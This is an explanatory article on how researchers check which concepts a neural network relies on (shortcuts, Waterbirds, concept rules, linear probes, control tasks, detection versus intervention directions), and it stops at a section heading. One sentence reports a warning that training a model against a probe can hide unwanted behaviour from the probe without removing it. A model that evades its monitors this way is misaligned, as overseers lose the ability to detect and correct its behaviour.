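# Checking which concepts a neural network uses, and making it use the right ones

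## What it means for a network to use a concept, and why control may depend on it

Researchers who study concept use want to know which properties of an input a trained neural network relies on, and how to make it rely on the right ones. In this field, a concept is a property that a person can name and recognise in examples, such as "striped", "the applicant's gender" or "agrees with the user". Researchers study this because a network can give right answers for the wrong reasons. For example, an image classifier may recognise a water bird by the water around it, and it will score well as long as water birds appear on water.

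An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products, applies a fixed function to the sum, and passes the result to the next layer. The first layer receives the input as numbers, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and the last produces the output, such as a probability for each class. The list of numbers that one layer produces for one input is called an activation.

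A training algorithm sets a network's weights by repeatedly comparing the network's outputs with the desired ones and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. Engineers can read every number in the trained network's middle layers without knowing what any of them stands for. David Bau, who studies the insides of networks at Northeastern University, reduces this puzzle to two questions in the Persuasion interview *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*: "what does it know, and what does it use?"

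### Encoding, using and expressing

Suppose a network reads résumés and scores applicants. It *encodes* an applicant's gender if someone can read the gender from the activations of one layer. It *uses* gender if changing only the gender would change the score. It *expresses* gender if gender shows in its output, such as a written assessment that calls the applicant "she".

A network can encode a concept without using it. Suppose a late layer produces only two numbers, *a*, the years of relevant experience, and *g*, which is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. If the final score is 2*a*, the layer encodes gender perfectly, but the score doesn't depend on it. If the final score is 2*a* − 3*g*, a woman needs a year and a half more experience than a man to get the same score. The layer's activations are identical in both cases, so we couldn't tell them apart by inspecting that layer alone.

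Whether a network expresses a concept in its output is a separate question from whether it encodes or uses the concept. The résumé screener may write "she" in an assessment and give a score of 2*a*, which ignores gender, or it may never mention gender and give a score of 2*a* − 3*g*, which depends on it. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), who work at the company Goodfire, point out in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* that an outside judge can see that a résumé mentions gender but not whether the score depends on it. They call use "reliance", and give an example where it is wanted but expression is not: a language model has to recognise that a request is harmful in order to refuse it, but its reply should contain nothing harmful. They also use "expression" for how strongly a concept is present in the network's activations, which is close to encoding. The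 sensible rule for the résumé screener is that it may encode gender so long as its score does not depend on it.

Philosophers of cognitive science have long worked on the related question of when an internal state represents something rather than merely varying with it. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes three conditions from that literature and works out how to test them on language models.

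The activations must carry *information* about the property. Harding measures this as mutual information, *I*(*Z*; *h*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z* | *h*), which is the drop in uncertainty about the property *Z* once one knows the activation *h*. In practice one trains a probe, a small classifier that reads the property from activations, because the probe's expected loss is an upper bound on the remaining uncertainty *H*(*Z* | *h*). If half the applicants are women, *H*(*Z*) is one bit, and a probe with an expected loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about gender. A probe shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it, which *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes as a general problem for probing.

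The system must also *use* the information to perform its task. On Harding's counterfactual reading, it does so if it would perform the task worse when the later layers could extract less information about the property and the activation was otherwise unchanged. This is hard to test. Nobody knows in advance how the later layers extract the information, so it is hard to reduce what they can extract, and the same numbers encode many properties at once, so it is hard to leave the others unchanged.

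Finally, *misrepresentation* must be possible. In one of Harding's examples, a language model judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it mistook "waltzes" for a verb. In the hiring example, the activation for a man named Andrea might lie among those for women, and the later layers would then score him as a woman. If such errors were impossible, we could use representations to explain a network's successes but not its failures. Harding offers the three conditions as building blocks for a theory, not as a strict definition.

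Taken literally, the use condition is too narrow for checking a model for faults. If a screener's dependence on gender makes its choices worse, removing gender would improve performance and the test would miss the dependence. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives a rival list of conditions that avoids this problem. The internal state must carry information that the system can exploit, exploiting it must enable robust behaviour related to the property, and the state must play a causal part in that behaviour. Robust behaviour need not be successful. For example, someone who systematically misreads a map of Toronto reliably gets lost, but is still using the map. Counting any change in the output as use, whether it improves or worsens performance, follows the same reasoning.

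### Why test scores leave the question open

Engineers normally test a trained model on examples held out from the training data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) argue in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that this test often cannot distinguish models that work in quite different ways. They call a training procedure *underspecified* when it could return many models with about equal scores on held-out data. Which model it returns then depends on arbitrary details, such as the random numbers that set the starting weights.

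Their simplest illustration is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/*D*, where β is the transmission rate and *D* is the average length of the illness, so the early data determine only that difference. A β of 0.3 a day with a ten-day illness and a β of 0.7 a day with a two-day illness both give growth of 0.2 a day. In their simulation, parameter pairs that fitted the early data equally well gave peak forecasts that differed by orders of magnitude.

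The same thing happens with gender in a language model. D'Amour and colleagues trained BERT, a language model with 340 million parameters, five times from scratch, changing only the random seed. They then trained each copy further, twenty separate times, to rate how similar two sentences are. All hundred models did about equally well, with ratings that correlated with human ones at between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers also measured how much closer each model rated "a doctor is walking" to "a man is walking" than to "a woman is walking", repeated this across professions, and correlated the gaps with the actual share of women in each job. That correlation ranged from 0.3 in some models to 0.7 in others, and was only weakly related to a model's accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.21, with an interval reaching down to zero). So a model could rate similarity accurately with either a weak or a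 strong gender association.

In another of their experiments, ten models graded photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. The models differed only in the random starting point of the last stage of training, and their accuracy varied more on images from a camera type absent from training than on the standard test set. This is good evidence that models with equal scores can behave differently on new inputs, but it doesn't show which concept made the difference. The BERT experiment does identify the concept, but it used sentences written from templates.

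A *shortcut* is a concept that predicts the right answer in the training data but isn't what the task is about. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish two ways a model comes to use one. In the first, using the shortcut improves the score. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks recorded a doctor's judgement, which may have rested on more than the photograph showed, so the best predictor on those data would have used them. In the second, called underspecification, the shortcut and the intended concept do equally well, and nothing in the training favours either. Ordinary test scores don't reveal the problem in either case.

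### The Waterbirds task

Much of the research on shortcuts uses a single artificial task, which Sagawa and colleagues introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). The classifier must sort pictures into land birds and water birds. *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness* (2022) describes how each picture combines a bird from CUB, a collection of bird photographs, with a background from Places365, a collection of scenes. Most land birds appear on land and most water birds on water, with a minority the other way round. *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) reports 4,795 pictures for training, 1,199 for validation and 5,794 for testing.

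An average score can be misleading here. If 95 of every 100 test pictures showed the usual pairing, a classifier that looked only at the background would score 95% and get every exception wrong. Researchers therefore also report worst-group accuracy, the classifier's lowest accuracy across the four combinations of bird and background.

Because the images are composites, researchers can also put the same bird on both backgrounds and see whether the network's answer changes. The definition of use calls for this test, which natural photographs seldom allow. Fel and colleagues built a stricter version whose training set contains no exceptions, so bird and background are perfectly confounded and the training labels give no reason to prefer one over the other. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) mentions a known error in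 the original labels, where three species of land bird are marked "waterbird", so small differences between methods on this task deserve some caution.

### The case for control

The argument for controlling which concepts a model uses has three premises:

1. Test scores do not settle which concepts a model uses.
2. The concepts it uses shape what it does on inputs unlike those in the tests.
3. A concept that people have identified gives them something to check and something to change.

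If all three hold, anyone who is responsible for a model's behaviour outside the tests has reason to state which concepts it should use and to intervene when it uses others.

D'Amour and colleagues' evidence directly supports the claim about test scores. A critic can accept it and still ask for better tests instead of control, and D'Amour and colleagues do call for explicit tests of required behaviour. But the designer of such a test must first identify the concept to vary, and a failed test does not repair the model. D'Amour and colleagues also support enforcement by pointing out that when many models score equally well, requiring one that uses the right concepts need not reduce accuracy. In the case of the surgeons' ink, this requirement probably would reduce accuracy, at least on images that still have the marks.

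Almost by definition, the concepts a network uses affect its behaviour on new inputs. A bird classifier that uses the background will change some of its answers when the background changes. But using the right concepts does not guarantee correct answers, since a classifier might use only the bird itself and still misclassify an unfamiliar species.

The premise about checking and changing is the least secure. It assumes that engineers can find the concept inside the network and that their correction lasts. Fel and colleagues, who favour this kind of control, warn that training a model against a probe can stop the probe from detecting the unwanted behaviour without removing the behaviour.

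In *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation*, Schwalbe and Schels (2020) explicitly proposed that, given desirable concepts, engineers should "assess and enforce their usage". Both worked at the car supplier Continental. They considered the methods recommended by ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, insufficient for neural networks. They wanted evidence that a network's internal workings made sense, as well as evidence that it passed its tests. For instance, a network that classifies speed-limit signs ought to be able to detect digits and tell them apart. In their experiment, they looked for digits inside a small traffic-sign classifier with 98.2% accuracy. They planned enforcement but did not test it.

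### Concepts that people have no names for

The main objection is that a network may not work with human concepts. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) examines the common belief that a network which does a human task must have learned the concepts humans use for it. Freiesleben counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate about it. A network that distinguishes sweaters from shoes could rely on their overall shape, or on pleats and laces. It could also rely on fine textures typical of sweaters that no person attends to, or on accidents of the dataset such as colour.

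Freiesleben finds evidence on both sides. Engineers routinely reuse parts of a trained network for a new task with good results, so those parts must respond to something more general than the quirks of one dataset. Researchers have also shown that adding or subtracting a human concept such as "red" in a classifier's activations changes its predictions for fire engines. Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly in ways that cause a model to make errors, are evidence on the other side. Noise too faint for a person to see can make a classifier label a panda as a gibbon, which could not happen if the classifier used only human concepts. He follows Ilyas and colleagues, who concluded in 2019 that some of the features behind such errors are reliable predictors on ordinary images but are not ones that people use. He guesses that, for pure prediction, useful concepts of this kind probably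 far outnumber those that people use.

Researchers can also give a familiar name to an unfamiliar concept. They locate a concept in the network through examples of it, so if basketballs are the only orange objects among the examples, they may find "orange" when they are looking for "basketball". This method cannot find a concept that nobody could supply examples of.

One reply is that control does not require a full list of the concepts a network uses. Freiesleben himself allows that where safety is at stake, as in autonomous driving, it might be desirable to make networks rely on the features humans rely on, though he expects this to be hard and notes that the labelled examples are usually missing. Schwalbe and Schels likewise asked only for a preselected set of concepts. This reply works well when a network must use a concept, because an engineer can check that a sign classifier uses the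 digits without being able to name everything else it uses. It works less well when a network must not use one, because a résumé screener barred from using gender may rely on an unnamed pattern in the wording that correlates with gender, and a check on the named concept alone could pass it.

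## Specifying which concepts the model should use

A requirement on a model's concepts is only useful if a test could show that the model violates it. For example, a tester can check the requirement "changing only the applicant's gender must not change the score" by changing the gender on a résumé and comparing the two scores. The requirement "judge applicants on merit" can't be tested this way because it doesn't specify what to change.

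### Kinds of requirement

Most requirements take one of four forms, each a condition on pairs of inputs that differ only in the concept.

| Requirement | Condition on each pair | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Must use | The output changes in a stated way | Changing the first digit of a speed-limit sign from 3 to 5 changes the predicted limit from 30 to 50 |
| May use | None | A résumé screener may take account of degree subject |
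| Must not affect the output | The output stays the same | The applicant's gender |
| Conditional | The output stays the same whenever another concept is present | Ignore the background when the bird is in plain view |

Specifying that a model "may use" a concept keeps engineers from correcting too much. Without this option, someone who notices that degree subject correlates with gender might remove the subject too and make the screener less accurate. The conditional form suits concepts that are good evidence only when better evidence is missing. For instance, water is a reasonable clue when reeds hide the bird, but applying this condition requires someone to label whether the bird is visible.

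No finite number of pairs can prove that a model follows a "must not affect" rule, although a single pair can show that it doesn't. A practical rule therefore includes a range of inputs and a tolerance, such as "for nursing applications in English, changing the gender moves the score by at most 0.1 points in 99% of pairs".

The requirement also needs to define "differ only in the concept", because concepts depend on one another. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of replacing "round" with "rectangular", which also affects "wheel" and "car". In hiring, a tester might change the name and pronouns on a résumé but leave in the applicant's membership of a women's football club. A screener that marks applicants down for the club would then pass the test, because both versions mention it. The requirement should list what changes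 along with gender.

### Forbidding use or forbidding expression

If a concept should have no influence on a decision, as with gender in hiring, the rule should forbid the model from using it. When the decision needs the concept but the output should not contain it, the rule should instead forbid the model from expressing it. A language model that must recognise harmful requests to refuse them therefore needs one rule that the harmfulness of a request must affect whether it refuses, and another that no reply may contain harmful instructions.

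The opposite mistake is to forbid a model from expressing a concept when the problem is that the model uses it. A résumé-screening model barred from writing "she" can still use gender, and that use becomes harder to detect from its assessments.

### A workflow in five steps

Schwalbe and Schels propose a workflow for getting from concepts to enforcement, with example rules from pedestrian detection:

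1. *Choose the concepts and the relations between them.* They suggest two sources: the concepts that software needs to generate synthetic scenes for the task, and the concepts that networks already use in similar tasks.
2. *Define a formal language* with these concepts and relations as its vocabulary.
3. *Write rules in that language.* Some rules come from physics ("pedestrians usually don't fly") or from how concepts relate ("a head usually belongs to a pedestrian"). Others come from safety requirements, such as "pedestrian detection performance independent of clothing color".
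4. *Verify the rules*, automatically where a solver can handle them.
5. *Enforce the rules* that fail. The methods they consider most promising are retraining on counterexamples and adding a penalty for violations to the training loss.

Both the concepts and the wording of the rules need care. The concepts that similar networks use may include a shortcut they all share. The clothing rule concerns average performance, so a detector could satisfy it by missing as many people in red as in grey, even if changing a person's coat changed whether the detector missed them. If the coat must never matter, the rule has to apply to pairs of images that differ only in the coat. The rule about heads includes the word "usually" because an advertisement on a truck can show a head where there is no pedestrian, and a rule without exceptions would train the network to detect one there.

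A rule can make concepts sufficient or necessary for a class. Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, use stop signs as their example. "Red and octagonal implies stop sign" makes the two concepts together sufficient, and "not octagonal implies not stop sign" makes being octagonal necessary. They propose attaching small linear classifiers to a network's middle layers to detect each concept, then searching for slight changes to an image that break the rule. The search could find an image that the network still labels a stop sign although the octagon detector no longer responds, which checking only the label would miss. They have not yet tested the proposal, and a violation could also mean that the octagon detector is wrong.

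A network can be consistent with rules of this kind without using the concepts they mention. A network that reads only the word "STOP" would satisfy both rules on ordinary photographs, because real stop signs are red octagons. Showing that a network uses the shape requires a pair of images that differ only in the sign's shape.

### A formal rule and how to check it

Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, designed a language called Con-spec for writing rules about image classifiers. It has two basic statements, which "not", "and" and "or" can combine. *Predict(c)* means that the classifier outputs class *c*, and *a* > *b* means that concept *a* is more strongly present in the image than concept *b*. One of their rules is:

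predict(truck) ⟹ wheels > ears

If the classifier predicts "truck", wheels must be more strongly present than ears. Comparing two concepts avoids having to set a threshold for when "wheels" counts as present.

Checking the rule requires a number for each concept's strength. Mangal and colleagues obtained it from CLIP, a model that turns images and captions into vectors (lists of numbers), with the vectors for an image and a fitting caption pointing in similar directions. For each concept, they averaged CLIP's vectors for several captions, such as "a photo of a metallic object", to get a direction *q*. They then fitted a map from the classifier's activation *w* to CLIP's space, *z* = *Mw* + *d*, and used the cosine of the angle between *z* and *q* as the concept's strength.

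A solver then searches for a counterexample, which is an activation *w* that meets three conditions:

- it lies within a chosen region;
- the classifier's last layer labels it "truck";
- ears are at least as strong as wheels.

If no such activation exists, the rule holds throughout the region. The search took only seconds per rule because all three conditions are linear. This classifier's last layer is linear, and the length of *z* cancels out in the comparison of the two cosines.

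The classifier was 96.7% accurate on a ten-class task, but the rules held only in small regions. The first region Mangal and colleagues tried for trucks was a box that covered the range between the lowest and highest values of each of the activation's 512 numbers among images classified as trucks. This box contained many combinations of values that no real image would produce, and they attribute many of the violations to this kind of noise. Some smaller boxes had no violations, but only because each contained a single activation.

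Mangal and colleagues take a satisfied rule as a sign that the model predicts "truck" for the right reasons. A rule that holds over a set of photographs is weak evidence of this, since trucks have wheels however the classifier recognises them. A proof over a region is stronger evidence if the region includes activations in which ears outweigh wheels, because it then shows that the classifier stops predicting "truck" when that happens. A proof over a box containing a single activation cannot show this change.

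The proof also depends on how well CLIP's directions match what people mean by the words. Dankworth and Schwalbe object that CLIP may be imprecise about similar shapes, such as circles and octagons, and that checking only one late layer can miss simple concepts that are clearer in earlier layers.

Mangal and colleagues expect experts to supply the rules in practice, but for their study they derived 522 comparisons from image labels. They counted a concept as relevant to a class if more than 70% of the class's training images had it. This method would be risky for a real specification. In Waterbirds, for example, most water birds appear on water, so the method could count "water" as a relevant concept for water birds.

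### Collecting examples of a concept

More often, people define a concept for a network by supplying examples. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes the usual method. People gather examples that have the concept and examples that lack it, then train a linear probe to separate the network's activations on the two sets. As with the orange basketballs, the probe may pick up something other than the intended concept.

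Their example is a model that depends only on an animal's colour, and a dataset where 90% of the cats are white and 90% of the dogs are black. The table shows this example for a model that scores every white animal 1 and every black animal 0.

| Example set | White cats | Black cats | White dogs | Black dogs | Mean score, cats | Mean score, dogs | Apparent effect of "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
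| Confounded | 90 | 10 | 10 | 90 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Balanced | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

A tester using the confounded set would conclude that the model uses "cat", although only colour affects the model's score. A probe trained on this set could also use colour alone to tell the cats from the dogs with 90% accuracy, so the direction it finds for "cat" may mostly be a direction for "white".

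The best remedy is matched pairs, such as the same bird on land and on water, or the same résumé with a different name. For natural photographs, researchers can use a generative model to produce the missing half of a pair, though the model may also change something else. Where pairs are impossible, each class should have equal numbers of examples with and without the concept, and equal numbers for each value of any suspected confound.

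Some evidence suggests that balancing examples with and without the concept helps. When Schwalbe and Schels looked for representations of digits in their traffic-sign network, they usually got better results by first fitting the digit detector on equal numbers of image windows with and without the digit. With one standard loss, this raised the overlap between the predicted and true positions of "3" from 0.09 to 0.47, where 1 is perfect. They did not test whether the improvement came from the balance or from the extra round of fitting. They also had to make the windows large enough to cover the whole digit, because the lower halves of "3" and "5" look the same.

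Testers need to hold back some examples, because a probe can do well on the examples it was trained on and badly on others. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) used 60% of its images for training, 20% for tuning settings and 20% for the reported results. Both images in a matched pair should go in the same portion, or the test images will not be new to the probe.

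### How the dataset and the concepts affect the result

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how much an explanation depends on the images used to produce it. They explained the same scene classifier twice, once with concept labels from the ADE20k dataset and once with labels from the Pascal dataset. For the class "hockey arena", the top concepts included grandstand, goal and ice rink with ADE20k, but were plaything and road with Pascal. They also used each dataset to label 123 of the network's units, and 60 received very different labels. For example, one unit was labeled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

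Concept directions differed just as much between the two datasets. For 32 concepts, the directions from both datasets detected the concept well, with a mean AUROC of about 0.9 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). But the two directions for the same concept were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity below 0.1. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect this is because the datasets differ in content. For example, dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images.

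They recommend example images that resemble the model's training data. But in a shortcut test, the training data contain the correlation being tested, so the examples should show the same kinds of scene without that correlation.

They also found that concepts were often harder to learn than the classes they explain. The median precision score was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for scene classes. The class "bathroom" scored 43%, while the concepts "shower" and "bathtub" scored 19% and 11%. A network that detects bathrooms better than bathtubs probably doesn't recognise a bathroom by finding the bathtub. The comparison somewhat favours the classes, since the scene network was trained specifically to predict them, while each concept got only a linear classifier on another network's features.

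Anyone writing a specification should measure how well a network can detect a concept before requiring the network to use it. If the network detects the concept poorly, a "must use" rule may reduce accuracy, and a "must not affect" rule will be hard to check from the activations.

A short list of concepts is also easier for people to check. In a study with 125 online participants, Ramaswamy and colleagues found that people recognised 72% of the concepts present in an image when they had 8 to consider, but 57% when they had 32. The participants were judging explanations, but reviewing a specification against images is a similar task.

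### Looking for shortcuts that nobody named

A specification covers only the concepts that someone thought of. Yeh and colleagues describe a completeness score that estimates how much of a model's performance the listed concepts account for:

completeness = (accuracy from concept scores alone − accuracy of guessing) / (model's accuracy − accuracy of guessing)

Suppose a model with ten equally common classes is 90% accurate, and the best predictor that sees only the concept scores is 70% accurate. Completeness is then (0.7 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.75. Low completeness suggests that the model uses something missing from the list, but does not show what it is. The model may still use a shortcut when completeness is high, because the concept score for "wings" may also carry information about the blue sky behind them.

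*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen et al., 2019) describes an early method for finding candidates. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching his trainer's reactions. The researchers examined two classifiers of everyday photographs, a deep network and an older type based on Fisher vectors, which are statistical summaries of local image patterns. Both classifiers did well on the test set.

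For each photograph, the researchers computed a heat map that divides the classifier's output score among the pixels. The calculation works backwards from the output, dividing each unit's share of the score among the units that fed it, in proportion to their contributions. When it reaches the pixels, their shares add up to the whole score. The researchers then shrank the maps to a common size and used spectral clustering to group similar ones, so that a person could inspect a few groups instead of every map.

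The Fisher-vector classifier's maps for horse photographs fell into four groups. In one, the important pixels lay on the horse and rider, and in another, on hurdles and other riding scenery. In the other two, one of upright pictures and one of wide pictures, they were concentrated on a source tag, which is text marking where the photograph came from. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag. Cutting it out greatly weakened the classifier's "horse" response but barely changed the deep network's. Pasting a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher-vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

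They had already noticed the tag in individual heat maps, so the clustering only recovered a known fault. The deep network's aeroplane class is better evidence for the method. They had found nothing when inspecting the maps by hand, but the clustering revealed a group in which the network relied on the padding added at the image borders to make pictures square. This padding was mostly plain blue in aeroplane photographs, and changing how the padding was made strongly affected the network's output.

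Because the method groups maps by where the important pixels lie, it is more likely to find a tag in a corner than a tint across the whole picture. A person must also decide which groups are acceptable. For example, hurdles are also a shortcut for recognizing horses, but a person could easily mistake them for sensible context. Once someone has identified a shortcut such as the source tag, they can add a rule that it "must not affect the output" and test that rule using the edited photographs as matched pairs.

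## Finding the concept inside the network

Once someone has written a rule and collected examples of the concept, the next job is to find the concept in the network's activations. This takes a reader, which is a function that turns an activation into a score for how strongly the concept is present. Researchers usually build one in four steps:

1. *Choose a layer.* Nobody can tell in advance which layer shows a concept most clearly, so researchers often try several and keep the one whose reader does best on validation examples.
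2. *Collect activations.* They run the examples through the network and record what the layer produces for each. A language model produces an activation for every word or word fragment, so they must also decide which of these to record.
3. *Fit the reader* to some of the examples.
4. *Test the reader* on examples that played no part in fitting it or in choosing the layer, and compare the result with its score on meaningless labels.

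The most common tool for reading a concept from a network's activations is a linear probe. It multiplies each number in the activation *a* by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, which gives the score *w* · *a* + *b*. A training algorithm picks the weights *w* and the constant *b* that best separate examples with the concept from examples without it. The weights also define the direction in activation space along which the score rises fastest.

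A simpler method than training a probe is to compute the difference of means, *v* = (average activation with the concept) − (average activation without it), and score each activation *a* by *v* · *a*. This needs no training and has no settings to choose. A probe usually detects the concept more accurately, because training can reduce the influence of activation values that vary for unrelated reasons.

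A linear probe on activations of 384 numbers can almost always separate 385 examples perfectly, even if their labels are random, so it should be judged only on examples held out of its training. Some of those examples should come from contexts that weren't in the training set. The blog Astral Codex Ten points out that a network might represent cats in biology, cats as pets and cats as a metaphor in different directions. A probe fitted to one of these uses would then miss the others.

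The traffic-sign experiment by Schwalbe and Schels is an early example of this procedure. Their network sorted small images of German signs into 15 classes, five of which were speed limits. They chose the third convolutional layer, whose activations form a grid that roughly follows the layout of the image. A linear probe slid over this grid in windows three cells wide and four high, and predicted at each position whether the window was centred on a given digit, such as "3".

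Schwalbe and Schels's best probe for "3" reached an overlap of 0.47, which shows that the layer carries information about the digit. They could also set more than half of the probe's weights to zero without lowering the score, which suggests that a minority of the layer's numbers were enough. But the only speed limit in the dataset with a 3 in it is 30, so the probe may have detected the whole sign instead of the digit. They did not compare the probe with one trained on meaningless labels.

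### Control labels

A high score on new examples can still mislead, because the probe may have learned the task itself instead of finding the concept in the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from a layer that preserves the whole input. Such a probe could even learn to detect water birds from the raw pixels of photographs, which encode the concept only in the loosest sense.

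They studied ELMo, a language model from 2018, with probes that labelled each word's part of speech using one of 45 tags. For their control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. ELMo has no reason to encode these tags, so a probe can learn them only by memorising which word has which tag. They then defined:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

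| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes do equally well on the real tags. But the network with 1,000 hidden units does almost as well on random tags, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech. Reducing the hidden units to ten improved selectivity and barely lowered accuracy. Dropout, a popular way to limit overfitting by randomly switching off units during training, did not reliably help.

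Measuring selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe can more easily tell which word is present from the first layer, which helps it memorise.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for a baseline but criticises this one. In real language, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The best way to solve the control task is therefore to memorise the tag of every known word and guess the most frequent tag for new ones. The control measures only how well a probe memorises words, but a probe can also exploit other information, such as a word's position.

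Researchers can design a control to test whether a probe relies on a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning would recover the right answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well using only the position. One control gave all activations at the same position one random label. Another shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, so that only position could help predict them. All 50 probes beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.28 in AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

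In the résumé screener, a probe for gender could simply memorise first names. A suitable control would give each first name a random label and use the same label on every résumé. If a probe learns these labels as well as it learns gender, its score on gender is weak evidence that the network represents gender. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats low selectivity as inconclusive, not as proof that the concept is absent. Testing the probe on names absent from its training data would help show whether it relies on memorised names.

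### Directions for detecting and directions for changing

A probe can detect a concept perfectly and still give the wrong direction for testing whether the network uses it. Suppose a layer produces two numbers, *a*₁ = *c* + *n* and *a*₂ = *n*, where *c* is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent, and *n* is noise that varies independently of the concept. A probe with weights (1, −1) recovers *c* exactly, because (*c* + *n*) − *n* = *c*. But when the concept changes and the noise stays the same, only *a*₁ changes, so the activation moves along (1, 0) rather than (1, −1).

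Suppose that the later layers compute the output *a*₁ + *a*₂, which equals *c* + 2*n*, so it depends on the concept. An engineer can measure the output's sensitivity to a direction by moving the activation slightly along it and seeing how fast the output changes. Moving along the probe's direction raises *a*₁ and lowers *a*₂ by the same amount, so the output does not change. From this test, the engineer would wrongly conclude that the network ignores the concept.

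| Output | In terms of *c* and *n* | Sensitivity along the probe (1, −1) | Sensitivity along the true direction (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*₁ + *a*₂ | *c* + 2*n* | 0 | 1 |
| *a*₂ | *n* | −1 | 0 |
| *a*₁ − *a*₂ | *c* | 2 | 1 |

The second output shows the opposite error. It does not depend on the concept, but it changes when we move along the probe's direction because that also changes the noise.

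Haufe and colleagues described this problem in 2014 for recordings of brain activity, and Pahde and colleagues studied it in 2025 for concept directions in neural networks. Fel and colleagues state it in general form. If activations move along *v* when the concept changes, and the concept varies independently of everything else in the examples, the best linear probe has weights proportional to Σ⁻¹*v*. Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number in the activation varies and how the numbers vary together. In the example, multiplying by Σ⁻¹ turns (1, 0) into (1, −1). The probe's direction matches *v* if the activations vary equally in every direction, but real activations rarely do.

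The difference of means estimates *v* itself. In the example, the noise has the same average with and without the concept, so it cancels and leaves (1, 0). This works only if the examples are balanced in this way. If the noise were 0.5 higher on average in examples with the concept, the difference of means would be (1.5, 0.5), while the probe would still read *c* exactly.

Fel and colleagues tested whether the choice of direction matters in practice, using the version of Waterbirds in which bird and background are perfectly confounded. They trained a classifier on the 384 numbers that DINOv2, an image model they kept fixed, produced for each picture, and they penalised the classifier for being sensitive to a background direction. Worst-group accuracy was about 90% when that direction was the difference of means and about 80% when it was the direction of a logistic probe, a linear probe whose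 score gives a probability. They fitted both directions to the same balanced images. The gap was similar for a linear classifier and a nonlinear one.

They also tried a family of directions, each of which maximises *R*²*V*^γ. *R*² measures how well the position along the direction predicts the concept, and *V* is the variance of the activations along it. Setting γ to 0 gives the direction found by a least-squares probe, which depends only on prediction, and setting it to 1 gives the difference of means. As γ grows, the direction approaches the one in which the activations vary most, whether or not that direction is related to the concept.

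Worst-group accuracy was only 61% to 63% at γ = 0. As γ increased, it rose quickly, levelled off between 1 and 2, and then fell. The difference of means is therefore one of many directions that work about equally well. Fel and colleagues suggest that the least-squares probe does badly because it picks a direction along which the activations barely vary, so the classifier can still use the background through other directions. The evidence comes from one task and one image model. Fel and colleagues also used the same penalty strength for the difference of means and the logistic probe, and tuning it separately for each might have narrowed the gap.

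Recursive feature machines, which Beaglehole and colleagues applied to language models in a 2026 paper in *Science*, use a nonlinear predictor to find concept directions. The method fits the predictor to the activations and computes its gradient *g* at each example, the direction in which the prediction rises fastest. It averages the matrices *gg*ᵀ over all the examples to get a matrix *M*, then refits the predictor with distances between activations weighted by *M*, so that directions that strongly affect the prediction count more. After a few rounds, the method takes the leading eigenvector of *M* as the concept direction, because the gradients are strongest overall along it.

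This direction still comes from a predictor, so it can be wrong in the same way as a probe's. In the example with two numbers, a predictor that has learned to compute *a*₁ − *a*₂ has a gradient of (1, −1) everywhere, so the method would return the direction for detecting the concept. Distributed alignment search avoids this problem because it chooses a direction based on how swapping values along it changes the network's output.

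### Sparse autoencoders

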